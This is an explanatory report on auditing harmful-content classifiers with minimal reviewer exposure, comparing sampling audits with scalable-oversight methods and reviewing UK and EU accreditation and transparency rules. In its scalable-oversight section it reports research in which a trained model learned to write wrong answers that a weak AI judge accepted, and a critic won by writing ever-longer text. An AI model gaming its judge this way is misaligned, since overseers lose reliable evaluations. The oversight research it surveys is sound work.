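Adding classifiers reveals more of the errors but gives people more items to check. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and people would have had to review all of those to find 251 of the majority vote's 280 mistakes.

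An auditor who reviews only the disagreements and treats every agreement as correct will also get the error rates badly wrong. On the platform, A's precision would appear to be 77% instead of 49%, because 5,599 harmless uploads that both classifiers flagged would count as correct detections. Its recall would appear to be 98.6% instead of 95%.

Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says it typically isn't recommended because its estimates are biased. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on 86 results where a new test and an established one disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases, but the researchers were careful not to change any results, partly because they had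 run the third test only on the disagreements.

The auditor therefore also has to sample uploads on which the classifiers agree. A random sample of 20 uploads that both classifiers flagged would include about seven or eight harmless ones, enough to show that agreement is unreliable. This check would involve about 12 exposures to harmful material. The auditor can then sample separately from the uploads that both classifiers flagged and those that only A flagged. Reviewing 248 from the first group and 33 from the second would estimate A's precision to within 5 percentage points, with about 156 exposures instead of the 195 needed for a simple random sample. The uploads that both classifiers passed still need a large random sample, since only one in 34,000 is harmful.

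When classifiers agree, checking the items they were least confident about first may help find errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues took statements that models had jointly accepted and ranked them by the confidence of simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The ranking detected shared errors with an AUROC of up to 0.77 on familiar kinds of data, where guessing would score 0.5. On new datasets, the methods they tested scored only 0.64 to 0.66, so checking low-confidence items first can't replace checking a random sample.

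### Mistakes and unclear rules

Two classifiers may disagree about a video of a rough arrest because one has misidentified a baton as a gun, or because the platform's rule doesn't specify whether a lawful arrest can count as graphic violence. More training could fix the first problem, but someone has to rewrite the rule to fix the second.

Human labels can help to show whether classifiers disagree because a question is hard or because one of them is wrong. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and two AI judges assessed answers to riddles from different cultures. People disagreed with each other in 27% of the cases where the AI judges disagreed, more than eight times the rate in the other cases. Disagreement between classifiers can therefore point to questions that are hard for people too. In the other 73%, people agreed with each other, so one of the AI judges was probably wrong. The two judges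 also shared about two-thirds of their errors, and checking only the cases where they disagreed would miss many of these.

An auditor could have two people label each disputed item independently and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the rule is unclear. This doubles human exposure to the harmful material, and people may also disagree because the item lacks context, as trained police reviewers do.

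Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, used AI to look for unclear wording first. They were building a small language model that labels posts according to whatever written policy a platform gives it, and they needed policies with only one reasonable reading. Their method, Binocular Labeling, works as follows:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
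2. An AI labelling tool sorts the same posts twice, once under each version.
3. People review only the posts that received different labels, and use them to clarify the draft.
4. The process repeats until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, calculated here by treating one version's labels as the correct answers. If each version flags 1,000 posts and 900 of them are the same, F1 is 0.9 and people have to review the 200 posts that only one version flagged.

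A mismatch probably comes from the wording, since the same tool produces both sets of labels and a difference between models is ruled out. It may also reflect the tool's sensitivity to phrasing that a person would find clear. This makes the method a good way to improve a rule before an audit, and it greatly reduces how much people have to read. The method can't provide missing context, and Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

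It also has the same weakness as comparing two copies of one model. If the tool doesn't recognise a coded insult, it will pass the post under both versions, and nobody will review it. The F1 score measures how consistently the tool labels posts, so it could be 1 even if many labels were wrong.

CoPE may have learned some of the labelling tool's mistakes. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. On the researchers' own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91% and GPT-4o had 87%, but both scored 84% on an outside dataset. That dataset used a different definition of hate speech, which could also explain the change. If 3% of the posts with matching labels were labelled wrongly, reviewing 100 of them at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

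## Comparison with scalable oversight of AI

AI developers train and monitor models partly by having people judge the results, but the models produce more than people have time to check, and some of it is too complex for people to judge well. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. Some methods developed for this problem let a person judge material without seeing most of it, which an auditor of harmful content also needs to do.

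### How the term changed its meaning

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The developer therefore relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under a rug would do well on both measures.

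Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones, and using the careful ones to learn when the quick ones can be trusted. The AI being trained could also request careful evaluations where it would learn most from them. Auditors do much the same when they use a classifier's scores to choose which items to check, or use a few human labels to correct a model's labels, although they want to measure a system rather than train it.

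Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem differently, as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Some researchers now call this "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, explain that "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

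Recent research has concentrated on the newer meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code from automated research. Platforms' sampling audits are a narrow example of such oversight, since they use a few thousand human labels to assess decisions about millions of posts.

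### Too expensive, too difficult or too harmful

People may be unable to judge everything an AI system does for different reasons, and these affect what an overseer can do about it.

| Obstacle | Example | Could a person give a good label? | What more money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | Inspecting an office for hours | Yes | More labels |
| Too difficult | Checking research that no available expert understands | Often not | Better experts, if any exist |
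| Too harmful | Watching a video of torture | Usually | More reviewers, but no fewer exposures |

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It treats human mistakes caused by limited time or care as tractable, but considers the problem fundamental when people judge a task poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time.

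Reviewing harmful material is more like the oversight problem in which people can judge items correctly but can label only a few. A moderator who watches a whole video can usually tell whether it shows torture, but the auditor withholds it to protect her. Methods for making the most of a few good labels therefore carry over easily, while methods for helping people judge what they don't understand are useful mainly when the reviewer sees only part of an item. Recipes for nerve agents are an exception because they are both dangerous to read and difficult to judge.

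Harm also differs from expense because it depends on the correct label. Inspecting an office takes the same time whether it is clean or dirty, but reviewing an item exposes the reviewer to harm only if the item is harmful. A company also can't buy permission to view CSAM the way it can pay for more hours of inspection.

Rare failures are a problem in both fields. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that human oversight of every action by a very powerful model will remain too costly, so developers will delegate most of it to cheaper, less accurate AI judges. They think limited human checks will probably prevent harm in the average case but could miss rare failures. A platform has the same difficulty finding 500 misses among nearly 10 million passed uploads.

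### Debate over material the judge can't see

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" resembled blurred review. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters claimed different digits and chose which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. Part of the improvement must have come from the program having to choose between two digits instead of ten.

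In later experiments, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about science fiction stories that were hidden from them. Two human debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judges were right 84% of the time, after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

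In that study, debates between GPT-4 models didn't improve on a single GPT-4 adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results by selecting the AI debaters' most persuasive arguments (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help.

Debate has been less reliable when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), AI judges that couldn't see an article did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges that read it. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks with no hidden article.

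Newer tests suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

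*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar technologies, about half of whom started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would score 50%, so labels that are 57.6% accurate would be almost useless for checking a classifier. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

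The experiments with hidden stories are the closest match to reviewing harmful content, because the judges could have understood the evidence but did not have access to it.

### What a debate would look like for a violent video

One model could argue that a flagged video shows torture and another that it doesn't. Each would support its case with stills or crops, and software would check that these came from the original file. If one model made an operation look like an assault by cropping out the surgeon's gloves, the other could strengthen its case by showing them.

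Software can verify a cropped image more easily than a written description. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. A debater could mislead a reviewer who sees only descriptions in the same way, unless an authorised viewer checked the disputed details.

A more serious difficulty is that the fragment that settles the argument may be the worst part of the video. Reading only 3.5% of a science fiction story saves the judge most of the work, but seeing only the three seconds that prove a video shows torture may harm a reviewer almost as much as watching all of it.

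The statistical benefit is also modest. Suppose about half of the flagged items are harmful, and reviewers who see only fragments label 88% of flagged items correctly, the same accuracy as the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. An auditor could run debates on 680 items, have reviewers also view 256 of them in full, and combine the labels using the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The estimate of precision would be about as accurate as one from 400 full views.

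Reviewers would then see about 125 harmful items in full instead of 195, but would also see fragments of about 330 harmful items. This reduces total harm only if a fragment does less than about a fifth of the harm of a full item. Debates that used text alone might meet that condition, but nobody has measured how accurately reviewers would judge items from them.

Theory suggests that a judge may need to see very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their methods, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. The judge reads which step that is and checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

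log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. An auditor could think of this number as a kind of exposure limit.

The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the question breaks down into steps that can be checked separately. A long video partly fits the second assumption, since two models might disagree about only ten seconds of it. But deciding whether those ten seconds are real or staged may require watching all of them and knowing who filmed them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes, but its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. An auditor would have to measure both rates before relying on the guarantees.

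### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise a model on a task that is too hard for them. The researcher picks a task that experts can do but that neither the model nor non-experts can do reliably alone. Non-experts work on it with the model's help, and the researcher compares their answers with the experts'. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

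Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than both the model alone and people working without it. The researchers used existing correct answers in place of a live group of experts, as Kenton and colleagues note in their 2024 paper.

For harmful content, the non-experts would be ordinary staff who see a drawing, a blurred version or an AI description. The experts would be the few people authorised to view the original. If they have already labelled it, nobody needs to view it again for the test. If staff labelled 300 violent images from drawings and disagreed with the stored labels on 5% of them, the auditor would know the disagreement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and could decide whether drawings are good enough for that kind of image.

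Sandwiching is therefore a good way to test blurred review before using it in an audit. It would be harder to use for CSAM, since a drawing made from an abuse image may itself be illegal for ordinary staff to view. Those staff might have to work only from text or measurements that the police have approved for release.

### Learning from weaker labels

Debate and sandwiching are meant to improve the labels people give. Weak-to-strong training uses poor labels and relies on a capable model to do better than its teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With a change to the training that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Elasky and colleagues cite this work to show that a weaker model can, in principle, supervise a stronger one.

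A developer could similarly train a classifier on labels from blurred images or on a lawful proxy task. Suppose reviewers who see blurred images recognise only 70% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are random, they will label as harmful about 70% of the training images that show an obvious beating. A classifier that learns the most common label for such images will flag nearly all of them, so its recall can be higher than the reviewers'.

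This fails if the blur always hides the same detail. If reviewers can't see a thin cord around someone's neck, they will mislabel most images of strangulation, and the classifier will learn to label such images harmless. More labels from reviewers who see the same blurred images would only make the classifier more confident in that error.

The developer also can't tell from the blurred labels which of these has happened, since even a perfect classifier would disagree with many of them. Weak-to-strong training can reduce the number of exposures needed to build a classifier, but checking the classifier still requires some accurate labels, perhaps through a sealed test.

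### AI help for people who review harmful content

Google has tested AI assistance on harmful content itself. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) used 50,000 English comments that the company's reviewers had already labelled. The comments covered hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation, and included 10,000 that broke no rules. A PaLM 2 model, now several generations old, agreed with the reviewers on 90% to 98% of comments, depending on the policy.

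Thomas and colleagues also tried the model on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which concerned permitted content. The model could have removed 41.5% of the queue while still passing 95.1% of the violations on to reviewers.

This would greatly reduce reviewers' work but barely reduce their exposure to harmful material. Of 1,000 reports, about 100 would be violations. After filtering, reviewers would check 585 reports, including 95 violations. They would see only five fewer harmful items, all of which the filter had missed, and harmful items would make up 16% of their work instead of 10%.

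Acting automatically on the clearest violations would further reduce what reviewers have to see. In a test with equal numbers of violations and permitted comments, the model could have acted automatically on 82.5% of violent extremist comments, and 95% of the comments it selected were violations. But in a queue where only 10% of reports are valid, the same error rates would mean that only about 68% of removals were correct.

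In a separate pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a rule, and reviewers made the decision. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. The pilot compared volunteer reviewers' work with their own from the previous two weeks, so the gains could partly reflect easier content or more practice. The results also don't show separately how reviewers did when the model was wrong, and its highlighting might have misled them.

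### When assistance makes people copy the AI

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect on a different task, checking whether sentences written by AI were accurate. Their AI rater judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly compared with its 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

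The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work. Search results and quoted evidence helped raters, and using these raters' majority vote for the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they too often accepted wrong verdicts. An auditor could similarly give reviewers a video's translated caption, upload date and earlier copies, but not the classifier's decision.

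In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate without help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Sending only uncertain items to people would also leave many mistakes unchecked. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. Those 125 correspond to the harmful items that a platform's classifier misses because it gives them low scores.

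Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a wider range of tasks, including recognising deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, however, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall.

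Assistance made people less useful as a check on the model. When Sonnet was wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that could see three possible answers from Sonnet and a reason for each. The researchers didn't assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But a second form of assistance, which used a Gemini model, produced a similar fall.

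An auditor using these AI-assisted answers as reference labels would detect about one in five of the model's mistakes, instead of more than one in three. Reviewers in an audit should therefore record their own label before seeing any AI verdict, even if this makes them less accurate on average.

The same study also supports keeping people involved. Human groups' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. An unassisted person was therefore a more independent check than a second model, though people and models still shared many mistakes.

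### Where the comparison fails

Researchers in scalable oversight want methods that will still work when nobody can check the answer, but they experiment on questions with known answers so that they can score the methods. For most harmful content, police, hotlines or experienced moderators can supply the answer. An auditor can therefore measure how often a method fails on the harmful content itself, instead of assuming that success on questions about science fiction stories will carry over.

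Scalable oversight also usually faces a different opponent, a model in training that can learn to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The model increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

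Even then, the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

An ordinary moderation classifier produces only a score, not arguments that could persuade the auditor. Uploaders benefit from its mistakes and can crop or re-edit a video until it gets through. But they don't see the auditor's sample or the reviewers' labels, so they can't easily adapt to the audit. They can still make its results out of date, in which case the auditor needs new samples rather than a better judge. The audit becomes more like debate training if a platform has a model write descriptions for reviewers and then trains it on their approval.

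A persuasive but false AI description is less of a problem when someone can open the original material. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, and in Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human advisers misled judges 40% of the time. If AI descriptions misled reviewers that often, random spot checks of the originals would soon reveal it. Spot checks are much less likely to catch a problem that affects only one item in 10,000. They also can't help with an untested weapons recipe, because a model's explanation could persuade even an expert who reads the original of something false.

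### Harmful content as a test bed

Harmful content could give researchers a realistic setting for testing these methods, because reviewers' exposure really does need to be limited, the decisions affect people, and authorised organisations already hold labels for large collections. Most research on debate has had none of these advantages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

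A useful experiment would randomly assign moderators to review violent videos through text alone, text with one verified still, text with several stills, or the full video. Researchers could compare the moderators' labels with the stored labels and measure distress and intrusive memories over the following weeks. They could then estimate how much each additional fragment improves accuracy and how much harm it does. Auditors need both estimates to decide whether debate is worth using.

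The main objection is that this would test the wrong kind of weakness. Kenton and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier experiments for making judges weaker only by hiding a text from them. Future AI systems may also be better than people at reasoning, mathematics and other skills. A moderator who can't see a video but would understand it immediately has the same artificial weakness. Success with violent videos would be evidence that people can judge from partial information, but not that they can supervise a system whose work they wouldn't fully understand.

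The stored labels are also imperfect. If a debate leads a moderator to disagree with a label, the moderator may be right, but researchers couldn't open the item in a sealed collection to check.

Research on oversight would also have to protect its participants better. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ethics review and gave participants no content warnings, consent procedure or information about withdrawing, although some tasks concerned deception and potentially harmful actions. These omissions would be unacceptable in an experiment with real torture videos. Such an experiment should begin with moderators who already review this kind of material and give them the same protections as volunteers in a sampling audit.

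## What regulators and courts require of automated judgments

Some laws require evidence that a classifier is accurate, such as error rates from a test. Sampling audits and sealed tests can supply that evidence, but they can't satisfy laws that require a person to take part in a decision however accurate the classifier is. In the EU, a platform can't let software alone decide a user's complaint, and American police may need a warrant to open a private file that nobody at the reporting company has viewed.

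### What the British standards apply to

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can order a platform or search engine to use specific detection software. The order, called a Technology Notice, can cover terrorism content that users share publicly and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, a wider category than CSAM, whether users share it publicly or privately. Ofcom can require only software that it, or a body it appoints, has accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy.

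The government published the standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. An earlier draft set out their scoring system and accompanied the 8 May advice from the regulator, Ofcom, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). The minister could depart from that advice, so the final rules may differ in detail from the draft.

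Developers apply for accreditation voluntarily, and most moderation classifiers will probably never go through it. Each accreditation covers a single product. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection software, suggested accrediting hash matching as a method, but Ofcom refused because it wants evidence that each developer has checked its own product. Accreditation doesn't oblige anyone to use the product. Before issuing a notice that requires a platform to use it, Ofcom must get a report from an outside expert, warn the platform and decide that this is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom thinks it is unlikely to issue a notice where a platform's own tools already work well.

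In a June 2026 letter to the government on Ofcom's behalf, Griffiths (2026) listed accreditation among the functions the regulator was still setting up. The consultancy PUBLIC had estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation another 4 to 9 months. If the work began when the government published the standards, the first product would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

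### How the scoring works

The draft groups 16 objectives under four principles:

| Principle | What the developer has to show | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Test results, suitable data, reproducible performance and comparison with human judgment | 30% |
| Fairness | Checks for bias, careful data processing and decisions that people can understand | 30% |
| Robustness | Security, and reliable operation over time and under attack | 30% |
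| Maintainability | Plans for updates, quality checks, data management and customer feedback | 10% |

For each objective, the developer answers several questions and supplies documents. An assessor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading. The score is the percentage of available points earned. A product needs at least 80% for the objective on performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, 60% for each principle and 60% overall.

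Ofcom has published examples of the questions, including five on performance metrics. A developer graded 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 scores 21 out of 25, or 84%, and passes. One graded 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 scores 17, or 68%, and fails. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 give exactly 80%, so by the arithmetic alone a developer could pass with no usable evidence on one of the five questions.

The weights can't change the outcome. They add up to 100%, so a product that scores at least 60 on every principle will always score at least 60 overall.

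The threshold for each principle matters more. Suppose a developer scores 84 on performance metrics and exactly 40 on the other three technical objectives. With the published example questions, that adds up to 41 of 75 points, a score of about 55, so the product fails on technical performance even though it passed every technical objective.

### A score for evidence, with no maximum error rate

Developers must report the false positive rate, but the draft sets no limit on it. The classifier in the running example has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 49%. Another with the same recall but a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 9%. Both could get full marks if their developers tested them thoroughly and documented the results well. A poor classifier could even score higher than a good one if it were better documented.

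The results matter to some extent. The objective on performance metrics requires the developer to show that the product can detect the content and suits the services it was designed for. On some example questions, a product gets full marks only if it performs consistently or agrees strongly with people. But no number defines "strong", so the assessor has to decide what counts.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the number out. Precision depends on how common the harmful material is, and when Ofcom accredits a product it doesn't yet know which platform might have to use it. Ofcom expects to consider the false positive rate again before issuing a notice, when it will know the platform and can work out how many innocent users the product would flag. But the false positive rate varies less between platforms than precision does, so Ofcom could have proposed a maximum false positive rate,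 with a minimum recall to prevent developers from meeting it by flagging almost nothing.

The example questions give developers some reason to get outside checks. Full marks for overall performance require independent verification of the results, and full marks for handling difficult cases require independent evaluations showing that error rates have fallen. A developer with neither would probably get 1 point on each question, and two grades of 1 are enough to fail. If the final questions resemble these examples, few products could pass with only the developer's own tests.

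None of the 16 objectives concerns how many people have to view harmful material to produce the evidence. In the example question on labels, developers earn full marks if a diverse group of moderators checks the labels repeatedly, which improves the labels but requires more viewings of the material. A developer who sends every item to three reviewers could therefore score higher than one who sends only the doubtful items to a second reviewer. Ofcom could correct this by asking developers to report the number of viewings and justify any extra ones.

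### Objective 1.4 and the exemption

Objective 1.4 of the draft, "secondary validation", comes closest to addressing how to check a classifier when people can't review the material. It requires developers to compare a product's outputs with expert human judgment where possible, particularly in complex cases. Where people "cannot" validate the outputs, developers must take "other secondary validation measures". The draft doesn't define these measures or specify whether "cannot" covers material that people could view but that would harm them.

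A sealed test should satisfy the main requirement, because its labels come from police or hotline experts. Blurred review could count as another measure if the developer has established the reviewers' error rates. Agreement with a second classifier should count for much less, because both classifiers may make the same mistakes.

One of the example questions gives full marks only for strong agreement with people across a wide range of cases, including difficult ones, with few discrepancies. But experts also disagree with each other. The Dutch police reviewers who couldn't see each other's votes agreed on 89.4% of items. A classifier that agreed with each of them at that rate would agree with them as often as they agreed with each other. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the experts agreed before deciding whether a classifier's agreement with them is strong.

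Ofcom made an exception for developers who built a product without access to its training data or its inputs and outputs. They should look for other ways to provide evidence, such as asking whoever holds the data for a summary. If they still have none, they must explain why and how they checked. If Ofcom accepts the explanation, it leaves the affected questions, or the whole objective, out of the score. The same exemption covers the fairness objectives on bias and data processing.

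Some exemption is necessary, because otherwise a company could fail for obeying the law against possessing CSAM. But removing an objective can reward a lack of evidence. Suppose two developers each have 36 of the 60 points available for the other technical objectives. Ofcom excuses the first from Objective 1.4, so it passes with a technical performance score of 60. The second has data access and gets 7 of the objective's 15 points (5, 1 and 1) for its comparison with human judgment. It fails with 43 of 75 points, a score of 57, even though it has some evidence that its product agrees with experts and the first developer has none.

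The example questions may limit this problem. Ofcom marked only two of the three questions under Objective 1.4 as difficult for developers without data. The third requires a comparison with other methods on non-synthetic data. If Ofcom excused a developer from only the first two, the third would decide the whole objective. A grade of 1 would give a score of 20, so the developer would need a 5. An authorised body could provide the evidence for the third question through a sealed test, which would be better than no validation.

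### Why Ofcom decided not to test products itself

In December 2024 Ofcom proposed to audit each developer's documents and possibly also to test products that passed the audit. In the tests, Ofcom or a body it appointed would have run all products of the same type on the same data. Ofcom listed ten measurements, including recall, precision and the false positive rate, and planned to calculate a threshold for each from benchmarks. These numerical limits on errors were dropped along with the testing proposal.

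Ofcom had described several problems with finding suitable test data:

- Much CSEA material is illegal to hold without a specific legal defence, so Ofcom might have to get it from police under special agreements.
- Harmful content is rare on most services, but a test set with a realistic share of it would contain too little to measure detection well.
- The harmless part of the test set needs enough material that resembles the illegal kind, such as adult pornography for CSEA and religious content for terrorism.
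- A developer may already have trained its product on much of the available illegal material, which would make the product look better at recognising new images than it is.
- Both the technology and the material change, so someone has to keep updating the test set.

Ofcom could compensate for the rarity of harmful content by testing on a set that was half harmful and recalculating precision for a realistic prevalence. The overlap with training data is harder to address. Ofcom suggested retesting, before issuing a notice, on material collected after the developer submitted the product.

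PUBLIC estimated that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in its first year and £340,000 to £1.1 million in each later year. An audit alone would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million in the first year and £146,000 to £628,000 in each later year. Testing therefore makes up about four-fifths of the first-year cost at both ends of the range. The estimates are rough, since PUBLIC relied on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. It also warned that few organisations can lawfully handle CSEA material and that the test would need a secure site. The people it consulted preferred to keep such material on the tester's premises rather than in the cloud.

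In May 2026 Ofcom advised against requiring the tests for now, on legal, technical and cost grounds, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom says the decision would avoid undue cost and complexity. It also worried that developers, who don't have to apply for accreditation, would not do so if the tests were required. With few accredited products, a platform that received a notice might have little choice of supplier.

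Respondents to the consultation disagreed about what makes a good test. The National Crime Agency wanted a stated ratio of harmless to illegal items and a mix of real, synthetic and partly synthetic images. It thought that testing every product on the same real CSAM could help build trust, but asked who would lawfully supply and store the data. Videntifier, which makes matching software, wanted Ofcom to name standard databases. Google noted that definitions of terrorism and CSEA content vary between countries and companies. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own platform, since a product might perform differently there. Another respondent warned that even the shared industry databases of known files contain mistakes, which would make them imperfect as reference labels.

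Ofcom rejected requiring developers to test on named datasets, arguing that it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly or had processed the data in a way that improved the result. This is a good objection to tests that developers run themselves, but it applies equally to the results they will now submit for the audit. The obvious remedy is for someone else to run the test, which Ofcom decided against.

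The decision is defensible if accreditation only screens out poorly documented products and someone tests the rest before a platform has to use them. Ofcom has left open the possibility of such tests, but has committed only to considering in each case whether one is appropriate. A notice can last up to three years and apply to private messages. On a service that carries a billion messages a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a million false alarms daily. Several million pounds for independent tests seems modest compared with the consequences of relying on a wrong figure.

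### British law on authorised testing

PUBLIC reports that British law now allows access to CSEA material in defined cases, but few organisations qualify. Ordinary developers therefore still depend on those organisations to run sealed tests.

Testing an image generator raises a different legal problem, because the test itself may create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce CSAM. The government also planned to have experts design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

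Such permission would let testers measure directly what American developers have to infer from harmless substitutes. It wouldn't reduce exposure, since somebody would still have to judge the images or trust a classifier to do it. Testers could limit viewing by having a validated classifier sort the output and checking a random sample. They could also stop at the first confirmed illegal image if they only want to know whether the model can produce one.

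### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, other than small ones, to publish a description of how they use automation in moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language.

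The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or prescribe a formula for calculating error rates. In the running example, the classifier wrongly labels about 0.1% of all uploads, 51% of its flags are wrong, and the platform reverses about 10% of its removals on appeal. A company could call any of these figures its error rate. Readers can compare two platforms only if both state the numerator and denominator they used. Readers also need some measure of recall, which none of these three figures provides.

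The language breakdown could reveal failures like those Meta's employees described, but it also increases the number of exposures. The simple precision audit takes 195 exposures, so repeating it for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 4,680. Sampling by score band to minimize exposures alone would reduce this to about 1,500 if the scores worked equally well in every language. For rare kinds of harm, platforms may have to accept wider margins of error in smaller languages or combine several reporting periods.

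Google wanted Ofcom to accept the figures that platforms already report under the European rules. Ofcom agreed that these figures could be useful evidence for accreditation. Using them would save developers work and avoid a second round of viewing, but an assessor would still have to find out how the platform had calculated them.

### When software can't decide alone

The British draft doesn't require a person to check what an accredited product flags. On Ofcom's example application form, developers state whether they designed their product for full human review, partial review or automatic removal.

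European law is stricter about complaints. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of all but small online platforms a way to contest moderation decisions. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule applies even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Part of the reason may be that people can consider context the classifier never had, such as a nurse's request for a photograph. Users also have an interest in reaching someone who can change the original decision.

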